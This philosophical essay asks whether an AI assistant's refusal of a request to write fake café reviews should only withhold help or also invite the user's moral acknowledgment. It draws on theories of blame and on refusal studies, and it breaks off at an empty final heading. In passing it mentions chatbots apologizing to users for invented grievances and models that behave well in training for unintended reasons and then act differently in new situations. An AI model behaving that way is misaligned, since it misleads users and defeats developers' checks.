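# Should an AI's disapproval seek the user's acknowledgment or only prevent harm?

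## Two aims that disapproval can have

Some people ask AI assistants like ChatGPT or Claude for help with things they ought not to do, such as forging a reference or frightening a former partner. Companies train these assistants to refuse many such requests, and a refusal can have two aims. One is to withhold the help. The other is to get the user to see what is wrong with the plan and to answer for it. A person who refuses a friend usually wants both and seldom has reason to separate them. Designers of assistants have to separate them because they must decide what the assistant should write after "no", and a reply that serves one aim well can serve the other badly.

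A *harm-prevention refusal* aims only to withhold help, so it succeeds once the assistant does so, whatever the user thinks. *Communicative blame* is disapproval that a speaker addresses to a wrongdoer, asking that person to recognize a moral reason and to answer for what they did or plan to do. The philosopher Miranda Fricker proposed the term in *What's the Point of Blame* (2017) for what she considers the basic form of blame, from which other kinds derive. Blame in this sense need not be angry or stern, so a few polite sentences on a screen can qualify if they ask something of the wrongdoer.

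### A request and four replies

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write six bad reviews of a neighbour's café, each in the voice of a different invented customer. The user has never eaten there. Their complaint is that the café's deliveries start at five in the morning, under their bedroom window.

An assistant might simply write the reviews. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 16 models 200 harmful requests, 13 of them in a defamation category. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 17 percent of the defamation requests that a filter didn't block, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in its reasoning mode, declined all of them. If the assistant declines, it could do so in any of these ways.

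| Reply | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Honest alternative | "I can help you write an honest complaint about the deliveries. Should it go to the owner or to the council?" |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't write these. Fake reviews are dishonest and could damage someone's business." |
| Challenge | "I won't write these. The owner would lose customers over meals that nobody ate, and she couldn't reply to people who don't exist. What would you say to her about that?" |

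The bare refusal can succeed completely even if the user learns nothing from it. Even if the user concludes that the assistant is prudish or broken, the assistant still has not written the reviews.

The honest alternative may do more good, since the deliveries might actually stop, but it too can leave the user's opinion of fake reviews unchanged. Perhaps the user prefers a letter to the council only because it looks more likely to work. If the assistant drafts the letter immediately, the reply comes close to a *safe completion*, which gives as much help as is safe and leaves out the harmful part. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a less noticeable variant called partial compliance, which gives general information on the subject without stating a refusal. Here the assistant might explain what makes a restaurant review persuasive, and the user might never notice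 that it had declined anything.

Unlike these replies, the challenge can fail by going unanswered. Say the user reads it and closes the window. The café is as safe as it would be after a bare refusal, but the assistant got no answer to its question. The philosopher Coleen Macnamara gives a similar domestic example in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*. She demands that her children clean their rooms, but their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms instead. The demand still fails, because its aim was to get a response from the children. Macnamara defends the view that blame also aims at a response from the person it addresses.

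Seeking the user's acknowledgment may also help prevent harm. A refusal withholds only one assistant's help. The user can still type the reviews by hand or take the request elsewhere, and *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) treats refusals as something that can affect both which model people choose and whether they make risky requests. A user who sees the owner's side is presumably less likely to look for another way. So someone who cared only about protecting the café could still want the challenge. But they would value the user's answer only as a means of preventing harm, and would be just as happy with a warning about legal penalties if it stopped the user equally often.

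The refusal with a reason is the hardest to classify. It is certainly a *rebuke*, a statement to someone that their act or request is wrong, whether or not it invites an answer. It would also count as blame under the coding rule in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear. That rule covers any reply that even implies that an act the user is considering would be wrong.

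An assistant can rebuke a user without asking for a response. It can say "Fake reviews are dishonest" to explain its own refusal, as a locksmith might explain why he won't open a door for a stranger, or to give the user a reason to accept or contest. Zheng and colleagues define this type of refusal simply as one in which the model declines and gives its reasoning. Li and colleagues separate refusals that cite the assistant's own rules ("My guidelines won't allow me") from those that cite the wrongness of the act, which they argue place the blame on the requester. Yet their codebook, which has entries for calling a request wrong and for recommending a better course, has none for asking the user to respond to the criticism. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found chatbots advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate", which is closer to instructing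 them than to inviting discussion.

The wording alone often doesn't show which aim the disapproval has, and how the assistant responds to the user's reply is a better guide. If the user writes back that the owner started it, an assistant that takes up the point is treating its reason as something the user can answer, while one that only repeats its sentence is not. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that word-for-word repetition leads to an "interactional dead end" in which the user escalates or stops.

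### What the user does next

*Compliance* means that the user drops or changes the request, for whatever reason. "Fine, forget it. What time does the pharmacy close?" is compliance, and nothing in it reveals why the user gave up. (Research on refusals mostly uses the word for a model that does what the user asked. Here it describes the user.)

*Uptake* requires more of the user, who must understand that the assistant has given them a moral reason and treat it as something to answer, by accepting or disputing it. A user might dispute it by saying, "Her vans wake my children at five every day. Why should I worry about her takings?"

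*Acknowledgment* means accepting that the reason applies to oneself, for example by admitting a wrong, apologizing or making amends. A user might say, "You're right, she'd suffer for something she didn't do. I posted one last night and I'll take it down."

*Resentment* is anger at being wronged or demeaned, in this case by the disapproval itself. A resentful user might say, "Who are you to lecture me? I asked for some writing and you treat me like a criminal." Resentment differs from the frustration of a user who wanted six reviews and got none. Zheng and colleagues define frustration as feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed, all of which people also feel towards objects such as printers.

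These reactions can occur in most combinations, though acknowledgment always includes uptake, since nobody can accept a reason they have not understood. A user who says "I know it's a rotten thing to do, write them anyway" acknowledges the objection without complying. A user can also take the review down and still resent the AI for bringing it up.

The user who argues about the vans belongs on the same side of the line as the user who apologizes, because arguing offers a justification, and people offer justifications when they think someone might fairly ask for one. By replying this way, the user also concedes that damage to the owner needs an excuse. In discussing a psychological account on which blame opens a negotiation over its own terms, Stafford (2015) similarly suggested that a message has come across as blame to the extent that its recipient feels a need to engage with it or deny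 it.

Philosophers often require more. Macnamara reports a consensus that uptake of blame consists in sincere acknowledgment of fault, typically guilt that the wrongdoer expresses through apology and amends. She quotes Stephen Darwall, who holds that resentment seeks "the other's acknowledgment of having wrongfully injured one". It makes sense to use separate terms for taking a challenge seriously and admitting fault, because the user might have a good answer. The reviews might be for a school lesson on spotting fakes, and the neighbour might have agreed to the use of her café's name. If only a confession counted as taking the challenge seriously, the question that ends the challenge would not be a real question.

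The resentful reply is a borderline case. The user has plainly understood that the assistant disapproves, but criticizes the assistant instead of responding to its reason. The complaint is about *standing to blame*, the entitlement to blame a particular person, which a critic may lack even when the criticism is true. Making that complaint is not in itself uptake of the point about the owner, though a user who is angry about the lecture may well go on to argue about the vans.

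Suppose a user writes back, "I'm working on a novel. Write six bad reviews that a character posts, and use the café's real name." If the novel is a pretext, the user has treated the refusal as an obstacle. The message doesn't address the owner's losses, and it would have served just as well if the assistant had refused because of a banned word. So there is no uptake. There is no compliance either, because the user is making the same request in different words.

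Users have had plenty of practice rewording requests that were refused for non-moral reasons. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who asked ChatGPT to answer a job-interview question in its own voice. ChatGPT replied that an AI language model has no personal qualifications, so the student asked how a person could answer the question and soon had a sample response. Another student typed a one-word insult and left after ChatGPT could not see two pages of a colouring book. Both refusals concerned what the program could do, so rewording was sensible, and the insult looks like frustration. People who have learned from such refusals that rewording works will try it on moral ones too, so an attempt to get round a refusal is weak evidence that the user has weighed the reason and rejected it.

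Some rewordings do address the assistant's reason for objecting. A user who writes "I did eat there once and the soup was cold, help me say that" has dropped the invented customers. The message doesn't show whether the user dropped them out of regard for the owner or because the assistant will write this version.

### How an assistant comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. At that stage, it may well follow a request for fake reviews with fake reviews. Developers then train it on sample conversations, some of which contain refusals. Next, the model produces two replies to one request, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes replies like it more likely. Written rules can guide both steps. In constitutional AI, as described in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography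 to AI* (2026), a model drafts a reply, criticizes it against a principle from a written list and revises it. Its developers then train it on many such revisions. Anthropic's 2023 list used wording suited to choosing between replies, "please choose the response that is ...", as *Living constitutions* (2026) notes. Its replacement, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, relies more on explanation and judgment, but still names help with defamatory claims about real people as something to avoid. Anthropic uses this document to make training examples and rank replies, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's comparable document, the Model Spec, as a target for training and testing. It acknowledges that models can miss this target, for instance when they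 give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

Many services also run a filter, a program separate from the model that classifies requests or replies and blocks the unsafe ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter whose developers specified, for each topic, both the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism or legal discussion. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) audits OpenAI's filter alongside its models. When a filter blocks a request, the user may receive no text from the model, as happened with 9.5 percent of Li and colleagues' requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a block can withhold the café reviews, but it cannot be communicative blame because it gives the user no reason to answer.

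Training affects how to interpret the refusal that gives a reason. The AI writes "Fake reviews are dishonest" because training has made such sentences likely after such requests. When the judges in preference training compare only the replies, they can prefer a reply whether or not any user would answer it.

### Machines that address and users who respond

One might therefore doubt that the assistant is presenting a reason to anyone. *Moral address* means presenting a moral demand or reason to someone as a person able to understand and answer it. Whether a machine can do this is a philosophical question, but researchers can study how users respond when a machine seems to do it.

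In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz raise the philosophical doubt about apologies. They observe that chatbots routinely produce text with the form of an apology, but that a real apology may need a speaker and moral agent of a sort that no chatbot is. Someone who agrees will probably also say that the challenge has the form of a question to the user but that nobody is asking it.

Even if machines cannot morally address anyone, the user might still read the challenge, feel ashamed and take the review down, as a person might after reading a poster. Every user might also ignore a machine that was fully capable of moral address. Counting apologies in an experiment therefore cannot show that they had a proper recipient, and we cannot predict what people will type from an argument that machines address nobody. Uptake, in the sense needed to describe users, requires only that they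 take the assistant's words as a moral reason put to them, whether or not the machine meant anything.

Whether a machine can address anyone still affects how to judge the behaviour. If no machine can, a user who types "I'm sorry" to the assistant has misunderstood what it is. A developer who designed the challenge to draw out that apology would then need to justify doing so, even if the café owner is better off.

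## What blame is for when it speaks to the wrongdoer

Philosophers developed the idea of communicative blame by thinking about people who blame other people, so this example puts a friend in the assistant's place. The café's deliveries wake Martin at five every morning, and he asks his friend Ruth to write the six fake reviews. Ruth doesn't want the café to suffer. She could pretend she has sprained her wrist, and if Martin believes her and drops the idea, the café is safe. Or she could tell him that it would be a rotten thing to do to the owner, and wait to hear what he says. The café may be equally safe either way, but Ruth treats Martin differently in the two cases, and the communicative theory of blame is meant to explain that difference.

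### Engaging with someone and managing them

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) drew the contrast on which most later work depends. He began with how much people care about one another's attitudes, apart from their consequences. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you won't resent the accident. Resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt are among what philosophers, following Strawson, call the *reactive attitudes*, which treat people as answerable for the will they show.

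Strawson then looked at what makes resentment go away. Some excuses concern the injury. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that the man who trod on your hand bore you no ill will, and you still see him as someone you could resent on another occasion. A plea such as "he's only a child" concerns the person who did it, and gives you reason to take what Strawson called the *objective attitude*, in which you see someone as a person to manage, cure or train. You can then feel pity, fear and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. You can talk to the person and perhaps negotiate, but Strawson thought you could only pretend to reason with them.

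With the sprained wrist, Ruth is managing Martin, though he is a competent adult. She has simply found something that will stop him. Strawson thought people can take the objective attitude towards healthy adults, as an aid to policy or a refuge from "the strains of involvement", but can't keep it up for long. He also recognized that people can mix this attitude with involvement. Parents train young children while beginning to treat them as people who can answer for themselves, and the balance shifts as the children grow.

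Some of the philosophers Strawson opposed in the free will debate justified blame solely by its good effects on behaviour. He agreed that blame has these effects, but objected that justifying it by them alone means seeing every offender from the objective point of view, as an object of policy, and leaves out the attitudes that blame expresses. A person who resents you withdraws some goodwill because they still expect something of you as a member of the same moral community. Asking for forgiveness is part of the same relationship, because you concede that the other person could properly resent the attitude you showed, and you repudiate that attitude.

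### Blame as a message and as a conversation

Strawson said that blame expresses attitudes. Gary Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French translation of a 1987 essay, argued that it also tells the wrongdoer something. He was trying to fill a gap in Strawson's theory. If resentment is a reaction to ill will, it is puzzling that people suspend it towards a spiteful child, who plainly shows ill will. Watson's answer was that resentment expresses a demand for reasonable regard, which makes sense only if the person it concerns can understand it. A small child may know what it is to hurt someone physically without yet understanding what it is to hurt their feelings.

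Watson pointed out that scolding a child often changes the child's behaviour, but he thought it fails as a moral demand. So on his view, blame can affect behaviour without succeeding as communication. He also distinguished blame from merely recording faults. Someone who only noted what others had done wrong would be a kind of moral clerk, and would not yet be holding anyone responsible.

In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), Michael McKenna treats the demand as part of an exchange. He holds that actions, like remarks, have a meaning, which depends on the quality of the will behind them. According to the University of Arizona's summary of the book, people who respond with resentment or indignation express their view of that meaning, and the wrongdoer can then apologize, justify the act, excuse it or reply in some other way. McKenna calls the three stages moral contribution, moral address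 and moral account. Martin's request is a moral contribution because it shows how little he cares about the owner's livelihood compared with his own sleep. Ruth addresses him when she tells him what she thinks of the request, and he gives his account when he answers.

The analogy is limited because people normally speak to be understood, and Martin didn't ask for fake reviews in order to tell Ruth what he thinks of the owner. A burglar's act may show contempt for the householder, but he would much rather nobody noticed it. McKenna's kind of meaning therefore can't depend on an intention to communicate. Manuel Vargas questioned whether the theory was really conversational, and McKenna (2016) defended it against him and two other critics in *Quality of Will, Private Blame and Conversation*.

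A justification does count as a proper reply in the model. Botting's *A dialectical model of moral address* goes further and asks whether rules for critical discussion could settle whether the accused should be held responsible. If they could, Martin might win the argument, and Ruth would then have to drop the charge.

Blame also hurts, and even someone who only wants a conversation with the wrongdoer has to justify that. In *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, McKenna (2019) assumes that blaming people to their faces typically harms them. He argues that permission to blame would not be enough to justify the harm, since the harm would still count against blaming and nothing would count in favour. He proposes that a blameworthy person can deserve the harm, and that it can be good apart from its results. This would give others a reason to blame but not an obligation, and prudence or the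 likely consequences could outweigh that reason. McKenna acknowledges that the proposal is controversial. Anyone who rejects it has to justify the harm by what blame achieves, which depends a good deal on how wrongdoers respond.

Macnamara expects more of a wrongdoer's response than the conversational model seems to require. She sides with the philosophers who count only an admission of fault as uptake, because guilt and resentment have matching content. If Bella resents Arnold, she sees him as having done wrong, and if Arnold feels guilty, he sees himself the same way. He has taken in her message emotionally, much as a person who catches another's fear comes to see the surroundings as dangerous. A wrongdoer who offers a justification has heard the message but not accepted it.

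Macnamara uses a biological sense of function to explain how resentment can be for getting an apology, even though people don't choose to feel it for that purpose. Pumping blood is a function of hearts because past hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Similarly, she argues, past resentment made wrongdoers feel guilty, their guilt led them to repair relationships, and those repairs held communities together. The communities taught new members to care about morality, and people who care about morality are prone to resentment.

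The first link in this chain, from resentment to guilt, is weakly supported. Macnamara cites research in which angry faces made people afraid and fearful faces spread fear, but says that no comparable studies show resentful faces producing guilt. She relies on ordinary experience instead, and concedes that people often respond to resentment with resentment or plain anger. Her claim about blame's function can still be true, because something can have a function without always performing it, as long as it does so often enough. For the same reason, we can't infer from her claim how often a rebuke will lead to an apology.

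### A foot on another person's foot

Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) explained in more detail what a person is doing when they make a moral demand. His main example is one person standing on another's foot. Schaab's *Kant and the Second Person* calls the two people Arnold and Bella.

Suppose first that Bella only winces. Arnold learns that she is in pain and that it would be better if the pain stopped. This gives him a reason to move, but the reason comes from the state of the world rather than from anything particular to him and Bella. A bystander who could pull him away would have the same reason to act. Arnold might also weigh her pain against other things he cares about, such as keeping his place on a crowded train.

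Now Bella says, "Get off my foot." She gives Arnold a further reason, which depends on her authority to make the demand. A review of Darwall's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the difference with a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. The private has to obey because the sergeant is entitled to give the order. The sergeant might also enjoy watching soldiers exercise, and the private might think that a reason to oblige him, but the order doesn't depend on it. If they belonged to opposing armies, the sergeant would lack this authority, and the same words wouldn't give the private that reason to obey.

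Bella claims her authority as Arnold's equal, not by rank, and he could say the same to her if she were standing on his foot. Her claim includes a right to hold him responsible. If he stays where he is without an excuse, he wrongs Bella as well as leaving some pain in the world, and she can resent him and ask him to explain himself. Darwall says such attitudes come with "an implicit RSVP". Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, thinks this kind of reason shows what it means to owe something *to* someone. A person responsible for a painting may have a duty to look after it, but doesn't owe the painting anything.

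Bella could also have said, "Move or I'll kick you." Darwall calls this goading. It works through Arnold's existing wish not to get kicked and needs no authority. Someone who makes a demand, however, presupposes that the other person can recognize it as legitimate and act for that reason. Arnold must be able to make the same demand of himself. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020) say in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint* that Bella wants Arnold to comply because he recognizes her demand as legitimate, not merely to obey. In their version of the scene, Bella then responds to his stepping back, which restores the relationship.

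These presuppositions also limit what Bella can demand. She is asking Arnold to accept her demand freely, so it must be one that a person of equal dignity could reasonably accept. She can tell him to move his foot, and presumably to say sorry, but not to carry her shopping for the rest of the year.

Finally, suppose Bella is asleep and says nothing. Arnold still wrongs her by standing on her foot. Schaab corrects critics who think that for Darwall an obligation begins when someone voices a demand. Arnold would be answerable anyway, to the moral community and to his own conscience. This matters for the café because the owner doesn't know about Martin's plan and has demanded nothing. Ruth can still make the demand as a member of the moral community, even though Martin hasn't injured her. She would feel what philosophers usually call indignation, the third-party counterpart of resentment.

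Darwall wanted the example to help support a broadly Kantian morality, because he thought that anyone who makes demands at all must accept the equal authority of persons. The reviewer doubts that this argument could persuade somebody who opts out of making and accepting demands. Korsgaard thinks people first find the authority to bind themselves in their own reflection, not in dealings with others. Isern-Mas and Gomila reject the impersonal standpoint from which Darwall judges which demands are justified, and ground the legitimacy of moral norms in the demands that people actually make and recognize. Someone could agree with any of these critics and still accept the difference between telling Arnold that it hurts, threatening him, and demanding that he move.

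### Remorse and a shared moral understanding

Arnold could accept Bella's authority and still have little idea why anyone minds about feet. Miranda Fricker expects blame to do more. In *What's the Point of Blame*, she argues that communicative blame exists to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer to the blamer's through remorse, a painful recognition of what one has done. Martin would need to be pained by what the reviews would do to the owner, as well as agree that dishonesty is wrong.

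Fricker argues that blame can work even when the wrongdoer doesn't yet care. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who described blame as *proleptic*, meaning that it treats something as already true and may thereby help to make it true. Perhaps the owner's losses don't move Martin, but he wants Ruth to respect him. When she speaks to him as someone who can see that the owner matters, his wish for her respect may lead him to reconsider and find that he does see it. Ruth's blame would then have helped to create the shared reason she was appealing to.

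Blame could also produce an apology without changing how Martin thinks of the owner. He might say sorry only to end Ruth's disapproval, which he can't bear. He must also care about her opinion, so the same words from someone he despises would have less effect. Reaching a shared understanding may also require the accuser to change her view. If Ruth has misjudged the case, perhaps because the owner has agreed to the reviews as a joke, then she is the one who should change hers.

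### Silent blame, the dead and the unreachable

People often keep their resentment to themselves. T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), concluded that only expressions of blame are communication, and that blame itself is not, even in an incipient form. The usual reply to this objection, using Watson's term "incipient", is that unspoken resentment is communication in the making. Macnamara considers this reply weak because it doesn't explain what makes something incipient communication.

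She replies by distinguishing a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is already a message while it sits in the owner's garage, and so is an unsent email. Silent resentment can likewise be an undelivered message to the wrongdoer. McKenna and Fricker instead treat spoken blame as the central case and explain silent blame in terms of it.

Macnamara's distinction removes the apparent paradox, but it less clearly fits everyone who blames in silence, since some of them, like a person writing a diary, have no thought of delivering their blame to anyone. This dispute doesn't affect spoken blame. Scanlon himself accepts that expressing blame is communication, and that it may be pointless when the other person can't appreciate it.

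The dead are harder to treat as addressees. Watson mentions them in passing, saying that blaming them has only hypothetical implications for how one would treat them. Macnamara accepts that the dead can't receive a message, so blaming them goes wrong in one respect. She thinks it still seems proper because blame also concerns the past. It represents a person as having shown ill will, and that can be accurate even if the person has since died. She adds that a theory shouldn't rest on such unusual cases, but they aren't very unusual. People often condemn dead slaveholders and dictators, and few of them would agree that their blame had gone wrong.

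Matthew Talbert raised the most serious objection, which Macnamara quotes at length. Prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp surely blamed their murderers. Their condemnation still had a point when it failed to move the executioners, and Talbert finds it strange to suppose that the remote chance of a last-minute conversion made it appropriate. He argues that if blame can be appropriate when there is no hope of an answer, it can also be appropriate when the wrongdoer is incapable of answering.

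Watson replied that being unwilling differs in kind from being unable. White supremacists and gangsters occasionally return to a moral point of view when something reawakens moral feelings they had suppressed or confined. On his account, a psychopath has no moral point of view to return to. Macnamara cites the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that a promise to a donkey goes wrong because a donkey isn't the sort of creature one can make promises to. She says that blaming someone who has no capacity for guilt goes wrong in the same way, whereas blaming the camp guards was apt even though it failed.

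This answers the charge that communicative theorists must call all unsuccessful blame inappropriate. It is less convincing if one of the guards really was a psychopath. It would be odd to tell the prisoners that condemning him, but not the guard beside him, was like making a promise to a donkey. Macnamara admits that a full defence would need a theory of who is eligible for blame, and that she offers only preliminary remarks towards one.

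Watson had found a similar difficulty in his own view. He described Robert Harris, who murdered two sixteen-year-olds in California in 1978, laughed about it and ate the rest of their lunch. Harris later told his sister that he had chosen the road to hell and that there was nothing more to say. If moral demands make sense only between people who could discuss them, then someone evil enough to reject the whole discussion might escape blame, which Watson called a paradox.

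### Protest, signals and changed relationships

The prisoners' condemnation looks complete without a reply, and theories of blame as protest explain why. Pamela Hieronymi gave an influential version in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001). On her view, a wrong that nobody has renounced or condemned amounts to a standing claim that people may treat the victim this way, and the victim protests against that claim by resenting the wrong. The protest is complete even if the wrongdoer doesn't listen, so the victim can blame successfully without any acknowledgment. But an apology has a special role, because the wrongdoer who made the claim can withdraw it, which leaves less to protest against. Without an apology, the threat that prompted the blame may persist.

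Talbert went further in separating protest from the wrongdoer's response. In *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Moral Protest* (2012), he accepted that people sometimes blame in order to produce contrition, but argued that at other times they simply want to affirm their own moral standing and don't need the wrongdoer's acknowledgment. Macnamara objects that this can't be true of resentment as an emotion, because people don't decide to feel it for a purpose. She also notes that a thing can keep its function while someone uses it for something else, as a stapler used to hold a door open is still a device for fastening papers. Yet she grants that with spoken blame it makes perfect sense to look to the speaker's intention. So a person who says "this is wrong" can be doing nothing more than protesting, whatever function resentment has.

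Angela Smith's position in *Moral Blame and Moral Protest* (2013) is closer to the communicative theory. She thinks that people who blame want a moral reply, which can come from the wrongdoer, the wider community, or both. Someone today who condemns past slaveholders, for example, wants living people to keep acknowledging those wrongs. Blame can therefore succeed even if only others acknowledge the wrong, although Smith considers the wrongdoer's acknowledgment the primary aim.

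Macnamara agrees that blame has a wider audience, and compares it to an open letter, which has a named recipient but is meant for everyone to read. But she doubts that people stop wanting the wrongdoer's acknowledgment when the wrongdoer is dead. A frightened person has the urge to run from a charging gorilla even when running is the worst thing to do. Similarly, she suggests, people who blame the dead may still want a response they can't pursue. When the wrongdoer died centuries ago, Smith's account seems more natural than Macnamara's.

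In *Moral Torch Fishing* (2021), David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas argue that the many kinds of blame share the function of signaling the blamer's commitment to certain norms. Their title refers to men on a Pacific atoll who fish by torchlight, a method so laborious that it is a credible sign of how hard they work. Blaming also takes effort and may provoke a fight, so it can show that a person really cares about the norm. On this view, blame succeeds when others learn where the blamer stands. The wrongdoer may be among them, but doesn't have to agree or apologize.

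A theory of this kind can easily explain blame for the dead, as long as somebody is listening. Silent blame is harder to explain. Defenders of the theory can say that blame may have a function without performing it every time, but Macnamara defends the communicative theory in the same way. The signalling theory also seems to describe the prisoners' condemnation from the outside, because although it may well have shown their fellow prisoners what they stood for, it was about what the guards were doing.

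On Scanlon's own theory, you can blame people without expressing it to anyone. He holds that to blame people is to revise your attitudes towards them because their conduct has shown something that impairs your relationship. In one of his examples, you learn that a friend joined in cruel jokes about you at a party. You may then stop confiding in him and take less pleasure in his company. This can be bad for the friend, but in a passage that McKenna quotes, Scanlon insists that this is not what justifies the change. He thinks it is justified because warmth and trust have become inappropriate.

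Blame in this sense can succeed without acknowledgment and even without the friend's knowledge. An apology may still give you grounds to restore the relationship. Such blame can also hurt the friend if he finds out, even though it carries no message. As Scanlon remarks in a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judgments about people's moral selves are not "mere descriptions" to those who care about them. Smith criticizes Scanlon for leaving out any attempt, even an implicit one, to tell the wrongdoer that one rejects what they did, and Macnamara repeats this criticism. Macnamara regards blame as a way of *holding* someone responsible, which she thinks one can only do to the person concerned. Scanlon can reply that you blame the friend from the moment you stop trusting him, and that whether to bring it up is a separate question.

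### What prevention leaves out

In the earlier example of the sprained wrist, Martin believes Ruth, loses interest in the reviews and still wakes at five. Nobody posts anything, and the owner never hears about the plan.

On Strawson's view, Ruth has kept the peace by briefly stepping out of the friendship. Martin can't argue with her about the owner or reconcile with her afterwards, because he doesn't know that they disagree. On McKenna's model, Martin has shown what he thinks the owner's livelihood is worth, and Ruth's reply about a wrist doesn't address that. Darwall would point out that her excuse has nothing to do with what Martin owes the owner, since it would have worked equally well if he had asked for a birthday poem.

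Macnamara and Fricker would also find something missing in Martin himself, since he feels no guilt about what he planned and sees the owner just as he did before. It would still be missing if Ruth had told him the truth and he had shrugged. But he would have had the chance to answer, and Ruth would have treated him as someone able to answer.

A protest theorist would ask less of Martin. His request implies that he may sacrifice the owner's income for a quieter morning, and nobody has contradicted that yet. Ruth could do so with one honest sentence, even if he laughed at her. Hieronymi might add that the threat to the owner remains as long as Martin stands by the request. On Smith's account, Ruth could also seek acknowledgment elsewhere, such as from a mutual friend who agrees that the idea was shabby. For Shoemaker and Vargas, the problem is that nobody has learned that Ruth objects to fake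 reviews, which she could have shown just by saying "No, I don't do that."

On Scanlon's view, Ruth may have left nothing out. If the request made her trust Martin less with other people's interests, she was already blaming him while she held up her wrist. The only change he notices may be that she no longer leaves him her spare key.

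## Whether a machine can address a moral demand to a person

Suppose Martin takes his request to an AI assistant instead of to Ruth. The assistant refuses, points out that the owner would lose customers over meals nobody ate, and asks what he would say to the owner. The same words from Ruth would plainly be a demand from one person to another. It is less clear what they are when a language model produces them.

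Philosophers who doubt that a machine can make such a demand may think that it doesn't understand the reason it gives, doesn't care about that reason, has no authority to demand anything, or can't answer for itself in return. An assistant could lack some of these qualities but not others, and a rebuke may not require all of them.

### Understanding the reason

A parrot that has learned to say "shame on you" demands nothing of Martin, even if it speaks just after he asks for the reviews. It would say the same after a request for a birthday poem. Someone who understands a reason knows roughly when it applies and when it stops applying. If Martin replied that the owner had agreed to the reviews as a joke, Ruth would see that her point about lost customers no longer applied.

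Present assistants can usually see this too, at least in the sense that they drop or change the objection. They can also apply the same objection to a forged reference for a childminder. Gunkel (2020), in *Shifting Perspectives*, would still hesitate to call this moral knowledge. He points out that training gives a neural network weighted connections, which use statistical patterns to turn inputs into suitable outputs. That is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the network has moral knowledge. Describing Ruth's brain as cells passing signals to one another would also leave out her knowledge without showing that she has none.

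Magnus and colleagues report a similar dispute about whether chatbots can assert anything. Emily Bender and her co-authors hold that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, while Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think advanced chatbots probably have states at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues lean towards the sceptics, but they also give an argument about apologies that is meant to work even if the sceptics are wrong. They argue that an apology requires beliefs about oneself, and that a chatbot writes "I" only because people did so in the text it learned from. Someone who hears "I am angry" should conclude that the speaker is angry, not repeat the sentence as their own. This argument is weaker against a rebuke, because the assistant's main point is that the owner would lose customers, which isn't about the assistant.

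The challenge requires some understanding, because it ends with a question and the assistant has to follow the answer. But for that, it seems enough that the assistant handles the reason correctly when Martin argues with it.

### Caring about the reason

Ruth cares what happens to the owner. If she recited the same objection in a bored voice because her employer paid her to, Martin might feel that nobody had really objected.

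In *Can Machines Have Emotions*, Vaidya (2025) uses evidence about how people regulate their emotions to argue that no particular feeling or bodily state is essential to anger. The argument opposes a version of the assumption that caring requires feelings, which would exclude any machine that has none. If Vaidya is right, the lack of a racing pulse doesn't prevent an assistant from being indignant, though it doesn't follow that any assistant is.

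Caring might instead mean being committed to a norm. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* distinguishes such a commitment from a mere disposition to behave as the norm requires. A committed agent must also be prepared to criticize itself or accept criticism when it falls short. A system without this commitment merely conforms to the norm, and is incompetent rather than blameworthy when it fails to.

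Training disposes an assistant to object to fake reviews. To test whether it is also committed to honesty, Martin might falsely tell it that it wrote six fake reviews for his cousin yesterday. It may well apologize. Magnus and colleagues observe that chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user expresses a grievance, even a baseless one. Someone who accepts every criticism isn't judging whether any of them is true, so an assistant that admitted its real inconsistencies and rejected invented ones would have a better claim to be committed to honesty.

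A demand may not require caring. A magistrate who finds fly-tipping tedious can still require an offender to explain himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Pamela Hieronymi on which blame is a judgment that someone has shown ill will. Such a judgment can have the force of blame because people care deeply about how others judge their wills. On this account, an assistant might blame Martin without being angry, if it can judge. But Martin may not care what a program concludes about him, and then the blame would have no force. Fricker's hope that blame can awaken a concern the wrongdoer lacks faces the same difficulty, because it depends on the wrongdoer wanting the critic's respect.

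### The authority to demand an answer

A calculator can total a restaurant bill correctly without having the authority to make you pay it. Similarly, an assistant with flawless moral judgment could give Martin excellent advice without having the authority to demand an explanation from him. In Darwall's theory, a moral demand requires this authority. Ruth has it because she and Martin are equal members of the moral community.

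An assistant could have authority in the same way only if it were a member too. Otherwise its authority would have to come from a role people have given it or from someone it speaks for. Training a model to write demands doesn't by itself supply any of these. But the assistant needs no authority to tell Martin something true about the owner. If he then changes his mind because of what would happen to her, he has responded to a moral reason. It is unclear whether he owed the assistant a reply.

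### Being answerable in return

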